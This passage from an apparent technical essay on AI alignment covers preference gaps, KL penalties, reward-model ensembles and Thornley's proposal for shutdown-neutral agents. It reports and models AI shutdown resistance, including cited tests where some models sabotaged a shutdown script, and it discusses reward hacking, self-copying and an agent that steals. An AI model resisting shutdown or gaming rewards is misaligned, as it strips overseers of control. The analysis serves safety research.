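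Each run should continue until its log-odds have stopped changing, so the smallest bonuses may need the longest runs. With the members averaged, a bonus of 0.1 creates a hundredth of the variance that a bonus of 1 does, and in the idealised two-answer policy it takes ten times as long to learn from. Runs of a fixed length might therefore show a clear response to large bonuses and none to small ones, which is the same pattern a preference gap would produce.

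Eisenstein and colleagues raise a similar problem about comparing policies partway through training. Two policies may be equally far from the reference, yet one could still gain reward at that distance with more training. They therefore trained a separate policy for each coefficient, roughly to convergence. This takes a lot of compute with large models, so Shenfeld and colleagues ran part of their work on a small image classifier. The task was to identify whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so many different policies were equally good. A pilot of the present design could use a similarly small task before the 160 language model runs.

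### How many responses to sample

A bonus of s for one of two answers adds s/β to its log-odds. If the answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, a bonus of 0.1 adds 1 to the log-odds and raises that answer's probability to 73 per cent. If β is 10, the same bonus adds 0.01 and raises the probability to 50.25 per cent.

For small shifts, a standard comparison of two proportions needs about

n = 15.7 / ( p(1 − p) × (s/β)² )

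responses with the bonus and the same number without it, where p is the starting probability. This assumes a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. Multiplying beta by ten multiplies the sample by a hundred. The table uses the exact probabilities.

| Beta | Effect of a 0.1 bonus on an even split | Responses needed on each side | Effect when the answer starts at 5% | Responses needed on each side |
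|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% to 73% | 66 | 5% to 12.5% | 220 |
| 1 | 50% to 52.5% | 6,300 | 5% to 5.5% | 32,000 |
| 10 | 50% to 50.25% | 628,000 | 5% to 5.05% | 3.3 million |

At a beta of 0.1, about a hundred responses are enough to detect the effect on an even split. At a beta of 10, a developer who sampled a thousand responses would almost certainly find no significant change and might wrongly report a flat stretch.

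A non-significant result is weak evidence of a preference gap. The developer should first calculate the change that the penalty alone predicts, then check whether the data exclude it. Suppose 200 responses with the bonus and 200 without it both split evenly. The 95 per cent interval for the change is then about ±10 percentage points. This excludes the 23-point change predicted at a beta of 0.1, so something besides the penalty is keeping the policy from changing. At a beta of 10, the predicted change is too small for this test to detect.

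Larger bonuses are not a full solution. At a beta of 10, a bonus of 10 would move an indifferent policy from 50 to 73 per cent and the disagreeing ensemble to 71 per cent, so the disagreement would appear only as a two-point difference. A bonus of that size is also far outside the planted gap. Retraining with a lower beta is usually a better use of money than more sampling.

A developer who has the weights can often skip sampling. If one token decides between the two answers, the model's output gives that token's probability directly. The calculation should use a more precise number format than bfloat16, in which a raw score near 20 can change only in steps of 0.125, too coarse to show a shift of 0.01.

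Using exact probabilities does not reduce variation between training runs. If the final log-odds varied across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.3, detecting a shift of 0.01 would take about 14,000 runs in each condition, while detecting a shift of 1 would take only a handful. Each training run should count as one observation, no matter how many responses are sampled from it. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) applied the same principle to prompts. It used 1.35 million calls to language models but based its confidence intervals on at most 18 moral dilemmas, because repeating a question does not add a new dilemma.

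### Confounds in training

If a method's pessimism depends on beta, as it does in the formula in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, the developer should give the pessimism its own coefficient and keep it fixed while varying beta. One reason to use a plain minimum over gains here is that it has no such coefficient.

If the scores are known, a developer can easily check score centring by adding a random constant to all of one reward model's scores for a prompt and training again. Under relative pessimism the constant cancels out of the gain, so the policy should not change. If it does, the code is probably comparing raw scores. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the problem does not arise for reward models that learn from ratings of single responses, such as labels for factual accuracy.

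Planted scores leave out the errors that real reward models share. A second stage should therefore train reward models on simulated ratings, with one group of raters following the patients' scores and another the doctors'. Both models might learn to give long responses higher scores, for example, and the assistant could then change its answer in a way that both models reward, even though the planted scores still conflict. The developer would detect this by keeping the planted scores as a separate check. Eisenstein and colleagues similarly added a second evaluator, a language model that had not seen the ensemble's training data, because their main evaluator had learned from those data and might have shared the ensemble's mistakes.

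### Confounds in measurement

Randomising the order of the options, as the corrected DReST experiments did, removes one source of bias, but Huang found that it can leave others. The study tested ten recent models on yes-or-no questions about moral dilemmas, and separately varied whether the question asked about approving or opposing an action, which option came first, and how the options were labelled. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a bias of −0.91, made up of −0.70 from the word "yes" or "no" and −0.21 from position. GPT-5.6-Luna, with reasoning turned off, looked almost unbiased at −0.08, but with neutral labels it had a bias of 0.42 toward whichever answer was affirmative.

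Huang also fitted a curve with separate parameters for how far a framing shifts the choice and how sharply the choice responds to the strength of the model's view. Without separate parameters, a model that gives one answer 99 per cent of the time can seem unaffected by framing only because that rate is already near its limit. A bonus can seem to have no effect for the same reason, so the antibiotic experiment would benefit from a third reference policy that starts at an even split.

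The best way to avoid labels is to let the assistant write a normal reply and have another model classify it. When Huang did this, classifiers from two families agreed on 99.3 per cent of the replies both scored.

A change in sampling temperature can look like a change in beta. If one token decides the answer, a temperature of T divides the log-odds by T. An answer with a probability of 5 per cent falls to 0.3 per cent at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to 19 per cent at 2. Software that discards unlikely tokens can remove the answer altogether. Tests and sampling during training should both use a temperature of 1 and discard no tokens.

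### Disagreement on a policy's own responses

Measuring disagreement by scoring each trained policy's outputs mixes the effect of the reward models with the effect of the text, because policies trained with different betas produce different text.

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO at three values of beta, then trained each version further on grade-school math problems, using the average score of three smaller reward models as the reward. They conclude that a more cautious first stage leads to more exploitation of the reward models in the second. The average disagreement between the reward models rose with beta, from 1.80 to 2.03 to 2.09.

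The same three reward models scored every policy, so their disagreement on a fixed set of responses would have been identical at all three betas. The increase must therefore come from what the policies wrote. In the summarisation runs of Eisenstein and colleagues, by contrast, disagreement grew most when the KL penalty was weak. To separate the two effects, a developer should collect a set of responses before training, half direct answers and half referrals, and score it in every condition.

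The study's main conclusion is also shaky because it rests on only three values of beta. The measure of damage rose with beta, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8, but three numbers in random order would increase one time in six, so the reported p-value below 0.05 cannot be right. The paper gives no error bars, although it recommends that others repeat the experiment with at least three seeds. Beta was also not the only thing that changed between runs, since the second-stage penalty grew with it and each run used its own DPO model as the reference.

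The proposed mechanism has little support in the data. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that a high beta makes a policy less random and therefore easier to mislead, but the three policies had nearly the same entropy after DPO, between 0.81 and 0.82. The most cautious one became slightly more random in the second stage. Their theory is also inconsistent, since they state in the main text that entropy falls or stays level as beta rises but derive the opposite in the appendix proof.

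The measure of damage is also a problem. It is based on the "Goodhart gap", which is the reward models' score minus the true accuracy, each divided by the size of its starting value. The paper reports that this gap was mostly negative and interprets this as the reward models overestimating performance, but by its own definition a negative gap means the opposite. At the lowest beta the gap reached about −3 million, probably because the first accuracy reading was zero and the calculation divided by a number close to zero. The total damage counts only the moments when the gap was positive, so it ignores most of the training. The study illustrates the measurement problem well, but it is poor evidence that caution causes disagreement.

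### When retraining is not possible

Someone who has only the finished weights can measure the assistant's probabilities precisely but cannot tell how much the reference policy contributed to them. They can still improve an option in the prompt, for instance by adding a verified leaflet that the assistant could include in a direct answer. If the assistant's choice stays the same across a wide range of improvements, simple indifference is unlikely. But the result could also come from a heavy penalty for departing from the reference policy, several conflicting rankings, or a tendency to ignore such details.

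Comparing the assistant with its reference policy shows whether training shifted its answers, and in which direction. If the assistant answers directly 12.5 per cent of the time and the reference did so 5 per cent of the time, training raised the log-odds of a direct answer by 1. The assistant still usually gives the referral, but training was pushing it towards direct answers, which suggests that a penalty or an early stop limited the shift. No shift at all would fit a veto, equal scores or a penalty heavy enough to prevent any change.

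An experimenter can also imitate a weaker penalty without training. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) combines the raw scores that the two models give each next token, weighting the tuned model by λ and the reference by 1 − λ, to approximate a model trained with a coefficient of β/λ. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) trains a model to copy this mixture, so that only one model has to run. For a choice that depends on one token, the mixture multiplies the shift in log-odds by λ. With λ at 3, the assistant that had moved from 5 to 12.5 per cent would answer directly 51 per cent of the time. An assistant that had not moved would stay at 5 per cent for any λ.

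The method multiplies noise as well, so a chance shift of 0.05 becomes 0.5 when λ is 10. It also assumes that training finished and that one fixed set of scores explains the result, which some ensemble rules violate. Suppose the reference answered directly 5 per cent of the time and the tuned assistant, trained with beta at 0.1, does so half the time. Doubling the shift predicts 95 per cent direct answers at a beta of 0.05, so that is the beta to try if the developer can do even one more training run. A single reward model would give 95 per cent, but if training had maximised the lower of the average scores from the patients' and doctors' models, the figure would still be 50 per cent.

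## Does the cause of the gap matter for shutdown?

Thornley's plan for agents that let people switch them off requires real preference gaps between short and long runs. A model that chooses between run lengths at random only because a penalty keeps it close to its starting policy may still accept a worse result to keep running. It may not interfere with shutdown, however, if its starting policy didn't.

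### From a gap to neutrality

Thornley illustrates the argument with an agent that cares only about making paperclips. People want to shut it down, and it can either let them or resist, which would take the effort of making one paperclip.

| Choice | Total if shutdown comes early | Total if shutdown comes late | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

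An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. Now suppose instead that the agent has preferences only between runs of the same length. At either length, it prefers the result of allowing shutdown, which is one paperclip better. It has no preference between a shorter run and a longer one, so resisting would lose it a paperclip and only change the odds of each length. Thornley assumes that a competent agent will not give up a paperclip for such a change, so this agent allows shutdown. Thornley calls an agent neutral if it never gives up anything to shift probability between run lengths. Cullen and colleagues use "neutrality" for a different property, which they measure with an entropy score.

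The premise also applies to indifferent agents, but they would stop being indifferent if the long run improved at all. Thornley therefore needs a preference gap that no improvement can close.

He defends the premise with a story about an ice cream shop that picks each customer's flavour by spinning a wheel. On Mondays customers may choose a flavour instead, and on Tuesdays they may bribe the server to bias the wheel. It would be strange to accept the wheel on Monday and pay the bribe on Tuesday.

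He also expects training to teach agents to behave as the premise says. Users won't mind if a coffee-fetching robot picks at random between two identical cups, but its developer will train it not to spend the user's money on making the right-hand cup more likely. This argument is weaker for shutdown, because users often care whether an assistant finishes a long job, and training may then reward it for spending resources to make finishing more likely.

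The argument also assumes that a competent agent never assigns zero probability to any run length, because if it did, no later evidence could change its mind. Every practical choice is then between gambles over the same lengths, as in the table. Finally, the argument assumes that resisting shutdown nearly always uses resources that the agent could have spent on its goals. Thornley allows for exceptions, such as a factory that happens to cover the only off switch, and suggests installing several switches.

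### Testing a KL-penalised policy

Suppose a developer trains a policy with a KL penalty to make paperclips. When the choice is between a guaranteed short run with one paperclip and a guaranteed long run with three, the reference policy picks each half the time. Training adds 2/β to the log-odds of picking the long run. When the choice is between allowing and resisting shutdown, training adds 0.6/β to the log-odds of resisting.

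| Beta | Picks the sure long run | Resists, if the reference does so 5% of the time | Resists, if the reference does so 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 5.3% | 95.3% |
| 1 | 88% | 8.8% | 97.2% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 95.5% | over 99.9% |

When beta is 1 or 10, the policy chooses stochastically between the two lengths, so by the stochastic definition it has no preference between them. Yet it resists shutdown more often than its reference does, whereas a neutral agent would never resist.

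More generally, suppose that paying lowers the reward by c at either length and moves a share δ of the probability to a run whose reward is d higher. Paying then changes the expected reward by δd − c, and whenever this is positive, the penalised policy pays more often than its reference. If the two runs earn the same reward, paying only loses c, so training makes it rarer. The policy therefore moves in the direction the premise requires when the rewards are equal, but a large enough improvement to the long run reverses this, as it would for an indifferent agent.

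### Inertia as a safeguard

A heavy penalty could still be useful. With beta at 10, a policy that starts out resisting shutdown 5 per cent of the time ends at 5.3 per cent, even though resisting earns more reward. In an earlier essay, *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley warns that developers who try to train an aversion to tampering with the off switch may reward tampering they fail to notice. A KL penalty applies to every response, so it can limit a rise in resistance even if developers don't notice it.

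The penalty also compares the two policies prompt by prompt, so it tends to preserve how the initial model reacts when someone asks it to stop. Thorstad thinks discussions of shutdown neglect this reaction. His dog prefers to eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent that would rather keep running may prefer to stop once people ask, both because it cares about their wishes and because the request is evidence that continuing could do harm. If the initial model already behaves this way, staying close to it is valuable.

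Anchoring cannot rule out resistance altogether. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, the penalty forbids only responses that the reference policy gives zero probability, and language models give every response some probability.

Whether anchoring helps depends on the initial model. Thorstad describes a test by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models solved maths problems and learned that requesting the next one would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Thorstad reads most of the results for the other models as evidence against widespread resistance, and cites later work in which clearer instructions eliminated it in three leading models. But the four language models that Cullen and colleagues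 tested usually paid to influence shutdown even before fine-tuning.

Anchoring to a reference model that resists shutdown preserves that behaviour. Suppose the reference resists 95 per cent of the time and the developer changes the reward so that allowing shutdown scores one point higher than resisting it. With beta at 10, the trained policy still resists 94.5 per cent of the time.

The KL penalty toward a stochastic reference, which Cullen and colleagues list as an alternative to their own method, has a similar problem. It would keep the choice between run lengths random, but a reference that made every choice by coin toss would also resist shutdown half the time. A suitable reference would have to choose randomly between run lengths and not give anything up to change the odds, so it would already be neutral.

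A model's tendency to leave shutdown alone can also weaken over repeated rounds of training. If the developer makes the newly trained model the reference policy after each round, every round adds 0.6/β to the log-odds of resisting. With β at 1, five rounds raise the rate of resisting from 5 to 51 per cent, and with β at 10, the same rise takes fifty rounds. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) analyses repeated rounds of this kind, in which responses with equal reward keep the proportions they had under the reference policy. The model would therefore keep leaving shutdown alone only if resisting earned no extra reward.

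According to the formula, five rounds with beta at 1 have the same effect as one round at 0.2. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that starting with a smaller coefficient does not replace resets in practice. A developer should therefore test shutdown behaviour after each reset instead of relying on the formula. Continued training with no penalty would eventually make the paperclip policy resist shutdown nearly every time. It could also erase a trained preference gap if the new reward favoured long runs.

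The habit may also not extend to new situations. *The Shutdown Problem* argues that an agent may learn to avoid only the tampering methods that came up in training. A reference policy that leaves a visible shutdown button alone might still copy itself to another server, and a penalty for departing from that policy would preserve both tendencies.

### Would a committee give up its gaps?

Preference gaps that come from disagreement raise another worry. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell argue that members of a committee with vetoes would agree to a contract that removes its gaps. They give each man these utilities for three of the pizzas:

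| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose half the time they hold a mushroom pizza and can swap it for anchovy, and half the time they hold anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. John vetoes the swap to anchovy, and David vetoes the swap to pepperoni. The next table gives each man's average utility under every plan they could adopt.

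| Plan | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | 1.5 | 2 |
| Accept both swaps | 2 | 2.5 |
| Accept only anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Accept only pepperoni | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Both men gain if each gives up his veto. They eat anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni replaces mushroom. If one offer is more common than the other, a lottery can decide when a veto lapses, to keep the share of anchovy the same. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with gaps of this kind have an incentive to complete their preferences, which would be a problem for anyone who relies on gaps for safety.

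If anchovy stands for a short run, mushroom for a poor long run and pepperoni for a good one, the danger is that people can no longer decide when the agent stops. The contract leaves the overall chance of early shutdown unchanged, but the agent now shuts down when its prospects are poor and keeps running when they are good.

Thornley finds a related weakness in neutral agents, which may arrange in advance to resist shutdown if they receive good news. In his example, an agent could build a robot that would resist shutdown for it. Given late shutdown, the robot raises the agent's expected earnings from $2.50 to $3.33. The agent doesn't build the robot if it costs $1, so Thornley suggests making such arrangements expensive.

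Thornley replied to Wentworth and Lorell that their committee loses out only because it considers one offer at a time. Suppose the men hold mushroom and can get pepperoni only by accepting anchovy first. John vetoes the anchovy, so they keep mushroom, which both like less than pepperoni. This is a money pump, a series of offers that leaves an agent worse off by its own preferences. Thornley proposed that an agent should instead compare whole sequences of trades and reject any sequence if another is at least as good for every member and better for one. It may choose arbitrarily among the rest.

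Under this rule, the men would not end up with mushroom. In the table of plans, the rule excludes only the plan to refuse both swaps. The other three remain unranked, so the committee avoids the loss without completing its preferences.

The veto does protect the men from a different money pump. If they chose at random whenever they disagreed, they might swap pepperoni for anchovy and then anchovy for mushroom. With vetoes, they keep the pepperoni. Thornley's rule also prevents this loss, because an agent that has turned down pepperoni will not choose anything it likes less.

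Wentworth answered that agents rarely know which trades they will be able to make later. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen addresses much of this objection. He assumes that an agent's preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. At each step, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable now and follows any that none of the others has beaten at an earlier step.

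Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never chooses a plan strictly worse than another available plan. When the agent looks ahead and replans at every step, the proof covers uncertain events whose probability does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterward. The proof covers events whose probability does depend on those plans when the agent reasons backward from the end. Petersen added the comparison with earlier steps because backward reasoning with an older rule did not give this protection.

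Petersen also asks whether his rule would make an agent act as if its preferences were complete. He compares the agent to a hungry, thirsty mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but it could equally well have set off for the water. The harder case is an agent that has never considered some of its future options. Petersen proves that such an agent completes none of its preferences if no new options appear, and that if some do appear, the number of mutually unranked options limits how far it can complete them.

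These theorems show that agents can have preference gaps without choosing badly, but a trained model may not follow Petersen's rule. Thornley has also conceded that an agent may have no reason to protect its gaps. If it came to prefer anchovy to pepperoni, its later choices would not be worse by its current preferences.

The contract is a trade between evaluators that disagree, so an agent with only one evaluator cannot make it. The loss it repairs depends on applying the status quo rule to each offer separately. A model that keeps the status quo only because of a KL penalty has no conflicting evaluators, so this argument gives it no reason to change.

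A fine-tuning objective that averages over prompts before taking the smallest gain, like that of Fisch and colleagues, already includes such a contract.

### Disagreement does not guarantee neutrality

A committee of reward models can have a real gap between run lengths and still violate Thornley's premise. Suppose, in an example that is not his, that one model scores a long run 1.5 points above a short one and another scores it 0.5 points below. Resisting shutdown raises the chance of the long run by 80 percentage points but lowers both models' scores by one point at either length. The first model then scores resisting shutdown 0.2 points above allowing it (0.8 × 1.5 − 1), and the second scores it 1.4 points below (0.8 × (−0.5) − 1).

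The premise implies that the committee should prefer to allow shutdown, because it has no preference between the two lengths and resisting has a drawback. Under the unanimity rule, however, it has no preference between allowing and resisting either. If it keeps the status quo when its members disagree, it will keep doing what its starting policy did. Relative pessimism could therefore preserve a habit of resisting, just as a KL penalty can. The committee's failure to satisfy the premise is also a reason to doubt that competent agents satisfy it automatically, since each reward model is consistent on its own.

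The gap also exists only over a limited range of payoffs. If the long run improves by 2 points, both reward models score resisting higher than allowing shutdown, by 1.8 and 0.2 points, and the committee resists even if it started by allowing shutdown. Differences over what makes a good answer offer even less protection, since reward models that score answers about painkillers differently may all give higher scores to an assistant that stays on and finishes more work.

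### The price of neutrality

Thorstad compares a neutral agent to someone who decides not to pay taxes because he will be richer if he doesn't, whether or not he goes to jail. He forgets that not paying makes jail more likely. A neutral agent likewise picks whatever is best at each run length and ignores how its choice changes the length.

Thornley discusses a similar case, in which a driver refuses to pay $10 to protect her car and finds the windscreen smashed. Her reasoning fails because she would rather pay and keep the windscreen than save the money and lose the windscreen. A neutral agent has no preference between a long run and a short one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards, but this doesn't help a user who prefers the long run.

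One of Thornley's examples shows how large the loss can be. An agent that earns money for its user can work for $1 or steal $2. If it is still running afterward, it earns another $100. Working gives it a 99 per cent chance of continuing, and stealing gives it a 1 per cent chance. The expected total is $100 for working and $3 for stealing, but a neutral agent steals, because theft pays $1 more whether the run is short or long. Thornley answers that the agent will at least let people shut it down and retrain it to care about not stealing. Thorstad objects more broadly that agents trained to randomise between run lengths keep doing so however much more the longer run is worth.

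A KL-penalised policy would avoid this loss. If the reference policy splits evenly between working and stealing, and each dollar earns one point of reward, the trained policy works more than 99.9 per cent of the time even when beta is 10. This is because it responds to the expected total, which is also why the paperclip policy learns to resist shutdown.
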